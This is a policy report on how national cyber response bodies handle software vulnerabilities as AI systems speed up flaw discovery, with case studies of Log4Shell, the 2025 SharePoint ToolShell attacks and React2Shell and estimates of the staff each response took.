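# Preparing national cyber response bodies for AI systems that find and exploit vulnerabilities

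## What national cyber response bodies do when a flaw is found

A national cyber response body is a public agency or team that coordinates how a country or bloc of countries handles software flaws and cyber incidents. Many are called CERTs (computer emergency response teams) or CSIRTs (computer security incident response teams). The flaws, or vulnerabilities, are weaknesses in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to read data, take over a machine or stop a service. A response body tells the people who can repair a flaw about it, warns those who run the software, and helps when an attacker exploits the flaw before it is repaired.

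The pace of this work used to depend on how fast skilled people could find flaws, but AI systems have loosened that limit. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws on its own, some of them in code decades old. The model also writes exploits, the code or procedures that turn a flaw into access or control. In several hundred attempts on the JavaScript engine of the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit 181 times, compared with twice for its predecessor. CERT-EU, the response team for the European Union's own institutions, reports both results in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*. Response bodies therefore face more flaws to process and possibly more break-ins to clear up, and different staff handle each.

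### The bodies and their powers

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates vulnerability disclosure. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* covers ordinary business software, industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets. A disclosure team at Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research site, supports CISA by handling some of the cases. Bean (2026) describes the team's work in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling*.

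The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises the country and responds to major attacks on it. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and the government created it in 2016 out of units from GCHQ, the security service MI5 and elsewhere. CERT-EU serves only the EU's institutions, agencies and offices. European companies turn to their own country's team, since the NIS2 directive (European Union, 2022), which aims to raise standards of network security, requires every member state to have at least one.

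In Japan, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) receives vulnerability reports, and the Japan Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center (JPCERT/CC) deals with the developers. This arrangement dates from a 2004 ministry notice, according to IPA's *Information Security Early Warning Partnership*. The oldest of these teams, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), dates from 1988. It belongs to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University and is not a government agency.

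CISA can give orders only to civilian agencies in the federal executive branch. It does so through binding operational directives and, in urgent cases, emergency directives. Under the US Code, published by govinfo, a binding operational directive is "a compulsory direction to an agency". The directives do not apply to national security systems or to certain military and intelligence systems, according to CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives*. When CISA issued an emergency directive on Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server, in August 2025, civilian agencies had to act on it, but a hospital or bank with the same server could treat it as advice. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reported that CISA also addressed BOD 26-04, its June 2026 directive on patching priorities, to civilian agencies.

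The NCSC does not order anyone to act. Its leaflet for victims presents this as an advantage, saying that the NCSC "isn't a regulator" and will not pass a firm's information to one without permission. The leaflet adds that regulators often look favourably on firms that contact the NCSC early, which may reduce a fine. Ministers have also lacked the power to give orders. If hostile hackers had got into British water or energy networks, the government could not have legally directed the companies to act, according to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*, a policy paper updated in March 2026.

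The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would fill part of that gap. It would let the Secretary of State direct firms in regulated sectors, but only when necessary and proportionate to counter a risk to national security. A firm that refused could face a penalty of up to £17 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher. The Bill is not yet law; the House of Lords takes it up again on 7 December 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Regulated firms would also have to send a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The NCSC would receive these alongside the regulators, but would gain no power to direct firms itself.

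NIS2 mainly gives the national teams duties rather than powers. They must issue warnings, respond to incidents, collect forensic data and, when an organisation asks, scan its systems for weaknesses. Separate "competent authorities" handle supervision and fines, although a government may house them together with the teams. The same chapter, as given in Prighter's *Coordinated Cybersecurity frameworks*, requires governments to fund "adequate staffing levels" for the teams but sets no number. Japan's scheme, by contrast, consists of recommended actions.

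Most response bodies cannot make a private firm patch its software, but they can publicly disclose the flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is to announce a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has fixed it. CISA may do so 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, if the maker does not respond or will not agree to a reasonable timetable. The threat of disclosure puts pressure on software makers because their customers will read the announcement. It puts much less pressure on companies that use the software and have not updated it.

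### The life of a flaw

In an invented but ordinary case, many companies run the same file-sharing program on an internet-facing server, and a defect in its login page lets in anyone who sends a malformed request, without a password. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides what should happen next into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Attackers follow their own process at the same time.

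A researcher finds a flaw and builds a proof of concept, a small demonstration that it can be exploited. Publishing immediately would help attackers before a fix existed, so under coordinated vulnerability disclosure the researcher tells the maker privately and publishes once a patch is ready or a deadline passes. In July 2026, five agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom issued joint advice to software makers on receiving such reports, CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The agencies ask makers to post a clear contact point, acknowledge each report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

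Often a researcher reports a flaw directly to the maker, who fixes it, and no response body hears of it until the announcement. The researcher turns to a coordinator when the maker does not answer, or when the flaw is in a component that many makers share. CISA also finds cases through its own analysis and by monitoring public sources. According to Bean, its analysts search existing identifiers, old cases and earlier publications to check that the flaw is new, then open a case and put the researcher and maker in touch. This search becomes a larger part of the job if several people use similar AI tools on the same code, because they are likely to find the same flaws. CERT/CC may decline a case, depending on its scope and severity and on whether the centre can add anything.

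The deadline is a long-debated compromise. Private research teams commonly allow 90 days, a period that Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, did much to establish. The public coordinators CERT/CC, CISA and the Japanese partnership start from 45 days. They shorten the period when there is evidence of attacks and lengthen it when a fix requires changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC argues that a shorter limit would not produce faster fixes, because large organisations already find 45 days hard to meet. It also argues that without any limit, researchers who feel ignored tend to publish on their own to force the maker to act.

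AI makes this compromise harder because it strengthens the case for both shorter and longer embargoes. The agencies behind the July guidance warn that a long embargo may not reduce risk, because an attacker may find the same flaw independently. That becomes more likely as flaws get easier to find. But a maker that receives hundreds of reports instead of five needs more time for each, and a short deadline would then make flaws public before anyone has had a chance to fix them. Chris Gibson, who heads FIRST, an international association of incident responders, said in an interview in Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* that the old process had worked for individual flaws, but that he did not know how it would work at the new scale and speed.

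The maker now has to confirm the report. Its engineers repeat the odd request, check whether the login page lets them in, and decide how urgent the problem is. This process, called triage, takes time even when the report is worthless. In April 2026 HackerOne, a platform that pays researchers for finding flaws, stopped taking new submissions to its programme for shared internet software after a mix of good and poor AI-generated reports overwhelmed the people checking them.

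Once the maker has confirmed the flaw, the flaw needs a name that everyone can use. The standard public number for a disclosed flaw is a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a 2021 defect in the logging library Log4j. Organisations designated as CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers. The authority is usually the maker, which knows the product best. CERT/CC assigns the number when no affected maker is an authority, when one declines or cannot assign a number, or when several makers share a flaw and it is unclear who is responsible. MITRE, a not-for-profit company, runs the programme with funding from CISA. In 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, agreed to take a senior role in the programme, which relieved Gibson, who had feared that Europe would build a rival catalogue.

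A CVE number alone is not enough to decide what to fix first. NIST, the US standards agency, runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity, affected products and other details to CVE records. This work has grown harder as the number of records has climbed. Severity is usually a score from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9 and above counts as critical. Our login flaw would score near the top because the attacker needs no password and no help from a user.

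A flaw can have a high score without anyone attacking it. CISA tracks attacks separately in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. The catalogue covers a small fraction of all flaws and may be the most useful of the three lists for a busy administrator. CISA also sets priorities for federal agencies using a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization. An analyst answers a few questions, including whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they could automate the attack, to arrive at an action instead of a score.

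Meanwhile, the maker writes the patch. CISA and its partners advise makers to look for other defects of the same class while writing it, to let the researcher check it, and to release it without waiting for the next scheduled update. Ideally, the maker, researcher and coordinator then announce the flaw on the same day. A good advisory lists the affected versions, the severity, the remedy, any temporary workaround, and the traces an intruder would leave. National bodies repeat the advisory on their own sites so more people see it.

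Attackers read the advisory too, but they can find the flaw from the patch alone. They compare the program before and after the update to work out what the maker fixed, a technique called patch diffing. In the invented case, the new version contains one extra check on the login page, which shows what kind of request used to get through. An attacker then only needs to build that request. This work once required a specialist in reverse engineering. CERT-EU now describes attackers who automate the comparison, use AI to help write the exploit, and have a working attack within days. Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to install a patch, because they have to test it first and plan for what happens if it breaks something.

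The time to exploit is the gap between a flaw's disclosure or patch and the first known attack. When the attack comes before the patch, the number is negative and the flaw is called a zero-day. CERT-EU cites an estimate from Google's annual M-Trends report that the average has fallen from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven, and concludes that attacks typically begin before a patch exists. The average doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a few very early attacks can pull it below zero. If nine flaws are each attacked three days after the patch, and a tenth was secretly exploited for 100 days before its patch, the mean is about minus seven, yet prompt patching would have protected users against nine of the ten. The estimate also covers only flaws that were attacked, so it doesn't measure how many never are. The fall since 2018 is still large, and it makes ordinary monthly patching look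 slow.

Suppose criminals use the login flaw against several hundred companies within a week of the patch, which is known as mass exploitation. An intruder breaks into one company's system on Tuesday and creates an account, and the company installs the patch on Friday. The patch does not remove the account, so the intruder can still get in. Someone therefore has to carry out forensic triage, a quick check for whether an attacker entered the system before the update. If one did, a much longer investigation follows. The NCSC sorts incoming incidents by severity and assigns each significant one a lead from its incident team, who meets regularly with the victim. Sometimes the NCSC learns of an incident before the victim does and calls to tell them.

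### Five tasks and the load on each

From the response body's side, this sequence comes down to five tasks:

1. Receiving reports, which includes the search for duplicates and the first check on whether a flaw is real. The unit of work is a report, and false reports count.
2. Publishing identifiers and guidance. The unit is a flaw. One advisory costs about the same to write whether ten firms or ten thousand use the product.
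3. Finding exposed systems, that is, learning who runs the vulnerable version where an attacker can reach it. Much of this is automatic scanning, though somebody still has to work out who owns a machine and whom to call.
4. Getting patches installed. CERT/CC's chart of who does what leaves the coordinator's box empty at this point, because only the organisation that runs the software can deploy the fix. CISA can order federal agencies to do it. With everyone else a response body can persuade, remind and make the job easier.
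5. Helping organisations that have been broken into. The unit is a victim, and each one takes hours or weeks of an experienced person's time.

Four quantities describe the load on any of these. Arrivals are the new items that come in each week, the handling rate is the number staff can finish in a week, the backlog is the number of unfinished items, and the waiting time is how long a new item sits before somebody deals with it. Suppose a desk can close 40 reports a week and 50 arrive. The effect is hard to notice at first, but after ten weeks the backlog is 100 reports, and a new one waits two and a half weeks before an analyst opens it. If a 45-day deadline starts when the report arrives, more than a third of that time passes before the maker hears anything.

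Incidents are harder to handle than reports because they arrive in bursts. A team that copes with its yearly average may still fail in a week when several hundred victims call at once. Queueing theory can quantify this risk, as it does for the NCSC's incident team.

An AI system that finds a thousand flaws adds directly to the first two tasks, even if nobody ever attacks those flaws. The fifth task grows only when attackers use a flaw, and then in proportion to the number of organisations they get into, which can run to thousands for a single popular product. The work of finding exposed systems and getting patches installed could grow with either discoveries or attacks, depending partly on policy. If a body acts on every critical flaw, this work will rise with discovery. A body that waits for evidence of an attack will have far less to do, but will start late whenever the attack came before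 the patch. A response body that is short of people needs to know which tasks grow with the number of flaws found, and which only with the number attacked, before it decides whether to hire analysts to read reports or investigators to work in breached networks.

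## Log4Shell, 2021: the labour cost of one widespread flaw

Log4j is a free software library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are records of what a program does and where it fails. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a US non-profit, and programmers have built it into thousands of products. In December 2021 a flaw in the library, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, forced security teams in many countries to search for a component that they often did not know they had. President Biden had ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry specialists, to study major cyber incidents, and Log4Shell was its first case. The Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the main record of the episode, found much more evidence of labour spent responding to the flaw than of damage from it.

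### From private report to public attack

The defect dates from July 2013, when a user requested a new feature and supplied the code, which the project team accepted. The feature let Log4j fetch data through JNDI, a standard Java interface for looking up objects by name. Nobody noticed that Log4j would now treat certain text in a log message as an instruction to fetch data. An attacker could type that text into any field that a program logged, such as a username, and Log4j would contact the attacker's server and run the code it returned. The attack needed no password, so the National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The Review Board concluded that a reviewer with the right security experience could have seen the danger in 2013, but the project's volunteers lacked the resources for such a review.

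On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese firm Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a proof of concept. Apache judged that it could not keep the flaw secret for long, because so many people used the library. The project also develops its code in public, so anyone could read the proposed fix from 29 November. The volunteers merged the fix on 5 December and posted a test version the next day, without a security advisory.

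On 9 December the engineer wrote again to say that BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly blacked-out screenshot of a working exploit on the messaging service WeChat. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the test version, but could not confirm this. Apache brought its release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December.

That was 16 days after the first email, well within the 45 days that public coordinators normally allow. The speed did not help much, because anyone could read the fix in the public code before users could install it. The Board now advises open-source projects to treat making a code change visible as publishing the flaw. One technology company saw scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after publication, and five days later Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted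 400 attempted attacks a second. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI has since measurably changed the pace of exploitation.

The publicity also drew more researchers to the code, and they found more flaws. Apache released version 2.16.0 to fix the second flaw on 14 December, 2.17.0 on 18 December and 2.17.1 on 28 December. Counting the original fix, a company that wanted to stay current had to upgrade four times in under three weeks.

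The volunteers had to check each new report, assign it an identifier and build a release. Karwasz, who now leads the logging project, writes in *Lessons from Log4Shell* that they did this on their own computers and signed the results by hand, and that a full build took hours. The project has since automated most of this but is still short of people, and two active maintainers do most of the work on Log4j. Since July 2024, a scheme that pays researchers for finding flaws has brought in 140 reports on Log4j and two sister libraries. These led to 10 CVE identifiers, so someone has to read about 14 reports for each identifier assigned.

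### Why the library was hard to find

Security advisories usually name a product, so an administrator can check whether the organisation runs it. The Log4Shell advisory named Log4j, a component built into other software, and Apache does not know who uses it. By 14 December, almost 7,000 open-source projects depended on Log4j, in addition to the commercial products that contained it. Copies were often nested several components deep, where common scanning tools had trouble detecting them.

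Defenders also had to check systems that did not face the internet, because a web server written in another language could pass an attacker's text to a Java system behind it, which would log the text and run the attacker's code. *ED 22-02*, CISA's emergency directive of 17 December, told federal departments that ordinary scans would not find everything, so they also had to compare their installed software with a shared list, analyse code and search by hand.

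Teams that found a copy of the library often could not repair it. Apache's update fixed the library, but a company running another vendor's product usually had to wait for the vendor to include the update. In the meantime, teams deleted the dangerous file from the package, blocked outgoing connections or took machines off the network. Later guidance superseded some of these measures, so teams had to work on the same machines again.

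The Review Board spoke to representatives of organisations that already used software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program. None reported having used one to find Log4j. These lists should have shortened the search, but their formats varied too much and many entries lacked version numbers. The organisations that coped best had an accurate inventory of their systems and staff who knew how to use it, but few organisations had both.

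### What the national bodies did

In *Install updates to address serious vulnerability in Apache Log4j* (2021), the Dutch NCSC announced a public list of possibly affected applications on 11 December, one day after the patch, and warned that it was "by no means complete". CISA opened its own list two days later with help from the Dutch team and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, and invited others to add to it. Such a list lets one team do a search that thousands of organisations would otherwise each repeat.

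The quality of CISA's Log4j list depended on the vendors. ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned* counted about 2,100 vendors on it, of whom roughly a third had fixed the flaw. For more than half, nobody had recorded whether a fix existed or whether the flaw affected the product. An administrator could use the list to decide where to look, but would often still have had to phone the vendor.

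CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue on 10 December, which obliged federal agencies to fix it. An emergency directive a week later shortened the timetable, giving agencies until 23 December to list every system that took data from the internet and to patch, protect or remove the affected software. They also had to assume that intruders had already got into those systems, look for traces of them, and report to CISA by 28 December. CISA offered technical help to agencies that lacked the skills. In April 2022 it closed the directive and moved the remaining work under its standing order on exploited flaws.

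CISA officials told Federal News Network and other reporters in January 2022 that agencies had fixed thousands of internet-connected systems, though smaller agencies might need extensive resources to finish. CISA also asked outside researchers to probe the networks of the Department of Homeland Security. The researchers found 17 vulnerable systems that the department had missed in what was probably its most intensive search ever.

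Israel's cyber directorate combined its scans with a database of systems and records from internet providers to find exposed critical organisations and send staff to them. The UK's NCSC used a new scale for ranking flaws, developed after the attacks on Microsoft Exchange earlier in 2021, to decide how much of government to involve. It also gave out an advice kit and held a live question-and-answer session.

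On 22 December, agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published a joint advisory in response to active exploitation worldwide (CISA, 2021). By then defenders had been reading advice for nearly two weeks. The Review Board heard that teams were overwhelmed by the amount of well-meant information and wanted one authoritative source. But it also found that early sharing helped. Companies in a CISA partnership, for example, gave the agency 17 threat analyses days before publishing them.

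In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator, threatened legal action against companies that left customers' data exposed through Log4j. CISA relayed anecdotal reports that the threat prompted a good deal of repair work. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that private firms take a response body's advice more seriously when a regulator can punish them for ignoring it.

### The damage, as far as anyone knows

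At the same January briefing, CISA's leaders said they had seen no significant intrusions into federal agencies or critical infrastructure. Federal News Network reported that CISA knew of no compromised agency, but The Record's *CISA director* described minor incidents at agencies, including cryptomining, the theft of computing power to earn digital currency. The only damaging attack officials named was on the Belgian Defence Ministry, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CISA director*. Officials also admitted that they lacked the visibility to judge the full effect, according to SC Media's *CISA sees low levels of Log4j exploitation against agencies and critical infrastructure*.

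The Board reached much the same view in July 2022, with some surprise. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It had heard of ransomware cases and of intrusions by several groups, but many organisations did not record attacks through Log4j, and few had to report them. The count may be low because attackers lost interest, rapid patching worked or victims kept quiet, and the evidence does not show which.

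In February 2022, two months after the directive's deadline, attackers sponsored by the Iranian government used Log4Shell to enter a federal civilian agency through an unpatched server. They installed cryptomining software, stole passwords and reached the machine that controls the network's accounts. CISA noticed suspicious traffic in April, when it reviewed past monitoring records, and its investigators worked on site from mid-June to mid-July. The Board published its findings on 11 July, during that investigation. The public learned of the break-in that November, from CISA and the FBI's *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022).

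One missed server led to about a month of on-site work for an incident team. The Board expects vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. In 2025, 13% of Log4j downloads, about 40 million, were still of vulnerable versions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* (2025).

### Hours per organisation per flaw

One federal cabinet department told the government's chief information security officer that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from Log4Shell. This is the only figure in hours that the Review Board gives, and the Board does not name the department or break the total down by type of staff. It reports that such work, often lasting weeks or months, delayed other essential jobs, including the response to other vulnerabilities. It also warns that burnout could drive people out of the profession.

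ISC2 (2022), a body that certifies security professionals, polled 269 of them about the same period. Just over half said their teams had spent weeks or more than a month on the repair, and 48% reported teams giving up holidays and weekends. Some 27% said their organisation was less secure during the work, and 23% had fallen behind on their plans for 2022. The poll was small, and ISC2 uses it to argue for more hiring, which is in its interest. Still, the results support the Board's account that the staff who did the repairs were taken off other security work.

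The number of full-time staff an organisation needs to respond to widespread flaws is the hours it spends on each one, multiplied by the number of such flaws in a year and divided by the hours one person works in a year. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year (a 40-hour week less about seven weeks for leave, public holidays and training), one flaw like Log4Shell would occupy about 18 full-time staff for a year in a single department. Four a year would take that department 132,000 hours, or 73 full-time staff.

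Even 73 people would be too few at the peak. To finish each response in eight weeks, the department would need about 103 people working on nothing else, and 73 could cover only 70% of the hours. Between flaws, most of them would do other work. A department is therefore likely to keep borrowing staff in a crisis, and it needs to decide beforehand which work can stop.

The figure of 73 is a high-end estimate for several reasons. A cabinet department runs far more systems than most organisations, and the Board cited its total as an example of a heavy burden. Nearly half of the respondents to the ISC2 poll did not report work lasting weeks. Log4Shell also took an unusual amount of work because the flawed component was hidden, the attack was easy and the updates came in four rounds. Most flaws are in a product that an administrator can name. Some of the work should not recur, because a department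 that has built an inventory during one search can use it in the next. Existing staff also worked many of the 33,000 hours, so the figure measures all the work to be covered and is higher than the number of new posts needed.

The assumption of four a year is much less secure. *Critical Java vulnerability could help hackers compromise many popular applications* (Geller, November 2026) reported a flaw that could spread through other software much as Log4Shell did, although researchers cautioned that it would be hard to exploit. Responders might need to search for a flaw like that as widely as they did for Log4Shell, but with less urgency. There are also many more ordinary flaws to fix. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reported that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. If each contractor worked for just one month, at 150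 hours, the total would be 150,000 hours, more than four Log4Shell responses at the department's rate.

Nearly all of this labour falls on the organisations that run the software. The Board gives no count of CISA's own hours, though it recommends more staff for CERT/CC to coordinate flaws in shared components. A response body can still reduce these organisations' work. If a reliable list of affected products saved each of ten large departments a tenth of its 33,000 hours, the total saving would be 33,000 hours, or 18 people's work for a year. That would justify several full-time analysts to call vendors and fill in the entries marked "unknown".

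## SharePoint and React2Shell, 2025: attacks that outran the patch

Log4Shell took so much labour because teams could not find the flawed component. In 2025 attackers exploited flaws in two products that were mostly easier to locate, Microsoft's SharePoint in July and the web library React in December. But they broke into many servers before the owners had installed the patch, and the patch did not remove attackers who were already inside.

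### SharePoint, July 2025

Organisations use SharePoint to store documents and run internal websites, either as a cloud service or on their own servers. An attacker who combined two flaws in the self-hosted version could skip the login, read all the content and run code. This combination became known as ToolShell. The flaws did not affect the cloud service.

- May: Researchers demonstrated the two flaws at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest.
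- 7 July: Attackers began trying to use them, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025).
- 8 July: Microsoft released a patch.
- 17 July: A first wave of attacks began at 12:51 UTC. Eye Security's *From SOC Alert Triage to SharePoint Mass Exploitation* (2025) describes it as probably a test.
- 18 July: A much more successful wave began at 18:06 UTC. On the same day a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2603 started installing ransomware.
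- 19 July: Another wave began at 07:28 UTC. Microsoft announced the attacks under a new CVE identifier, in Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025).
- 20 July: CISA published an alert and added the new identifier to its KEV catalogue of exploited flaws.
- 21 July: Microsoft issued its emergency patch for SharePoint 2016, the oldest version it still supported.
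- 22 July: CISA corrected its alert and added the two original flaws to the catalogue.

Eye Security, a Dutch firm that monitors its customers' machines, uncovered the mass attacks after receiving an alert about one SharePoint server on the evening of 18 July. Its analysts first suspected a stolen password, but the server's logs showed no login. They traced the break-in to ToolShell and then scanned the internet for other servers with the same planted file.

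### Did attackers get round the first patch?

Early accounts held that attackers were exploiting SharePoint flaws before a complete patch was available. Microsoft wrote that its July update had only "partially addressed" the flaws under attack, and issued emergency patches for two bypasses, which are ways to exploit the same weaknesses on an updated server. The first alert, CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerability (CVE-2025-53770)* (2025), named one of the bypasses as the flaw under attack. Eye Security called the attacks a zero-day.

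CISA and Eye Security both withdrew their initial claims that attackers were exploiting the bypasses. CISA's updated alert, *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025), reported that attackers were using the original pair of vulnerabilities and that nobody was actively exploiting the bypasses. Eye Security issued its correction on 29 July and added that the 8 July patch should have protected a server against every wave of attacks it had seen. Rapid7's *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report* still describes attackers moving quickly to the bypasses. The corrections seem more reliable because CISA and Eye Security were each reversing their own first account, though Eye Security qualifies its correction with "seems".

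If the corrections are right, most victims had a working patch available for about ten days and had not installed it. Companies typically take 30 to 60 days to install a patch. Prompt patching would not have protected anyone attacked on 7 July, a day before the patch existed.

The confusion did little harm to people who followed the advice, because Microsoft's updates are cumulative and the emergency patch also covered the old flaws. But administrators who had patched on 8 July could not tell whether they were safe. For two days the KEV catalogue listed a bypass and left out the flaws that attackers were using. A response body that publishes within a day of the first report will sometimes get details wrong, so it needs staff available to correct them. CISA revised this alert on 22, 24 and 31 July.

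### Counting the victims

Most of the victim counts come from Eye Security. TechNadu's *SharePoint Exploits Impact 100 Entities* gave an early count of about 100 organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Tops Hit List as 396 SharePoint Systems Compromised Globally* reported the firm's fuller count for 18 to 23 July, which was 396 compromised systems among 27,000 scanned. The compromised systems belonged to at least 145 organisations in 41 countries, and government bodies accounted for 30% of the infections. Eye Security's own page and Rapid7 both give more than 400 systems, but Rapid7 credits independent researchers, so its figure is probably not a separate count.

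The true number is likely higher. Eye Security looked for one planted file, which it could recognise by the length of the server's reply, but Microsoft saw attackers use several other file names, and the attack could work without leaving any file on disk. Still, attackers did not break into every server they could reach. Censys, a company that maps the internet, estimated that 9,000 to 10,000 vulnerable servers were exposed, so the known break-ins amount to about one in 25. Eye Security thought the attackers had picked targets for their intelligence value.

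### Why patching was not enough

The planted file gave attackers a copy of the server's machine keys, which SharePoint uses to sign data that it sends to a visitor's browser and later accepts back. An attacker who has the keys can sign their own commands, and the server will run them even after it is patched. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst quoted by CyberScoop, warned of this on 19 July and urged organisations to replace the keys and look for break-ins.

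CISA instructed administrators to replace the keys, install the update, replace the keys again and restart the web server. The second replacement was presumably needed in case an attacker stole the new keys before they installed the update. Restarting the server could reload an attacker's code unless someone had first removed it by hand from two configuration files.

Replacing the keys did not remove the other things attackers left behind. Storm-2603 created scheduled tasks, switched off Microsoft's antivirus software, took passwords from memory and spread to other machines. CISA therefore told organisations to inspect their systems by hand, and warned that some of the malware was hard to detect. On 6 August, CISA (2025) published an analysis of six malicious files, including one that stole keys. By then some organisations had been searching for more than two weeks.

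This clean-up is separate from patching, and it falls on more organisations than the ones attackers entered, because every owner of a server that was exposed and unpatched has to check whether it is clean. According to Eye Security, more than 8,000 servers were still exposed in July. If each check takes half a day, 8,000 servers need 32,000 hours of work, nearly as much as one US department spent on Log4Shell. That is manageable when spread over thousands of organisations, but much harder for a small organisation that has nobody who knows what to look for.

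### Telling the victims

Private researchers found most of the known victims. Eye Security contacted dozens of affected organisations and gave each the exact address of the planted file. It also alerted several national response teams. Dutch volunteers began their own scans on 19 July and started working with Eye Security a day later, according to DIVD's *Sharepoint Mass-Exploitation (ToolShell) through CVE-2025-53770* (2025). They notified organisations directly, or through trusted intermediaries when they had no contact. CISA credited researchers with providing the information it used to notify affected critical infrastructure organisations.

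Calling victims takes far less labour than helping them. About 31% of the 145 known victims, or some 45 organisations, were in the United States. If it takes an hour to find the right person and explain the problem, one caller could reach all 45 in little more than a week. If each victim then needs two weeks of an investigator's time, which is modest beside the month CISA spent on site at one agency after Log4Shell, the work would total 3,600 hours and take 24 investigators to finish within a month. CISA's share would be smaller because many victims will hire a private firm instead. Even so, a response body can promise to call every victim much more safely than it can promise to investigate every case.

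Warning owners before a break-in falls between the two. If exposed servers were distributed like the compromised ones, at nearly three per organisation, about 3,000 organisations had at least one, perhaps 930 of them in the United States. Calling those 930 within a week, at an hour each, would take 23 people. Automated emails would take far fewer, if the response body already had a working address for each network.

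### React2Shell, December 2025

React is a free library for building web pages, originally developed by Meta. Its React Server Components feature runs part of a page's code on the website's server. In versions released before December 2025, an attacker could run code on that server by sending it a single crafted request, without a password. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 (React2Shell) vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) warned that default set-ups were vulnerable.

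- 29 November: Lachlan Davidson, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Meta, which confirmed it the next day, according to React (2025).
- 1 December: The React team had a fix and began working with hosting firms to test it and block attacks.
- 3 December: The team published the fix and the CVE identifier. Within hours, attackers were scanning for vulnerable sites and trying to break in.
- 4 December: About 30 hours after disclosure, the first genuine exploit began to circulate publicly, according to Davidson (2025), in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*. The security company Rapid7 had confirmed that it worked by 4:30 pm Eastern time.
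- 5 December: CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue at 10 am Eastern, as Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) records, and gave federal agencies until 26 December to fix it.
- 12 December: CISA's new, earlier deadline fell.

React was easier to search for than Log4j, except in Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Next.js includes its own copy of React, which many tools that check a program's components did not recognise as vulnerable. The makers of Next.js published a second CVE identifier for it to get round this, but the CVE programme later rejected the identifier as a duplicate.

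### Who measured the attacks

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million requests that matched the company's blocking rules from 3 to 11 December, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour. Many of these requests were not attacks. Several of the most common labels on them named commercial scanners or corporate security teams, although a sender can write any label. Security Boulevard's *Chain Reaction* (2025) reports attempts against more than 87,000 sites in 128 countries.

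Amazon Web Services (AWS) monitored decoy servers, which have no real users, so almost any visitor is suspect. It named two groups linked to the Chinese state, Earth Lamia and Jackpot Panda, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers*. AWS based the link on internet addresses that such groups had used before. It also cautioned, as quoted in Security Affairs' *AWS*, that several groups hide their origin behind the same networks, which makes it hard to attribute an attack to any one of them.

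Palo Alto Networks had traced break-ins at more than 50 organisations to the flaw by 10 December, and at more than 60 by the middle of the month. These figures are far smaller than the 582 million requests mostly because the firms were counting different things. The number of requests reflects how hard attackers and researchers were searching. The real number of victims must be larger than 60, since that count includes only cases one company confirmed, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

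The claim that attackers struck "within hours" also needs qualifying. No working exploit was public for the first 30 hours, so the earliest attempts must have been scans, failed attacks or attacks with privately written code. On 4 December, Rapid7 judged that broad exploitation had not yet begun.

### Blocking rules at the hosting firms

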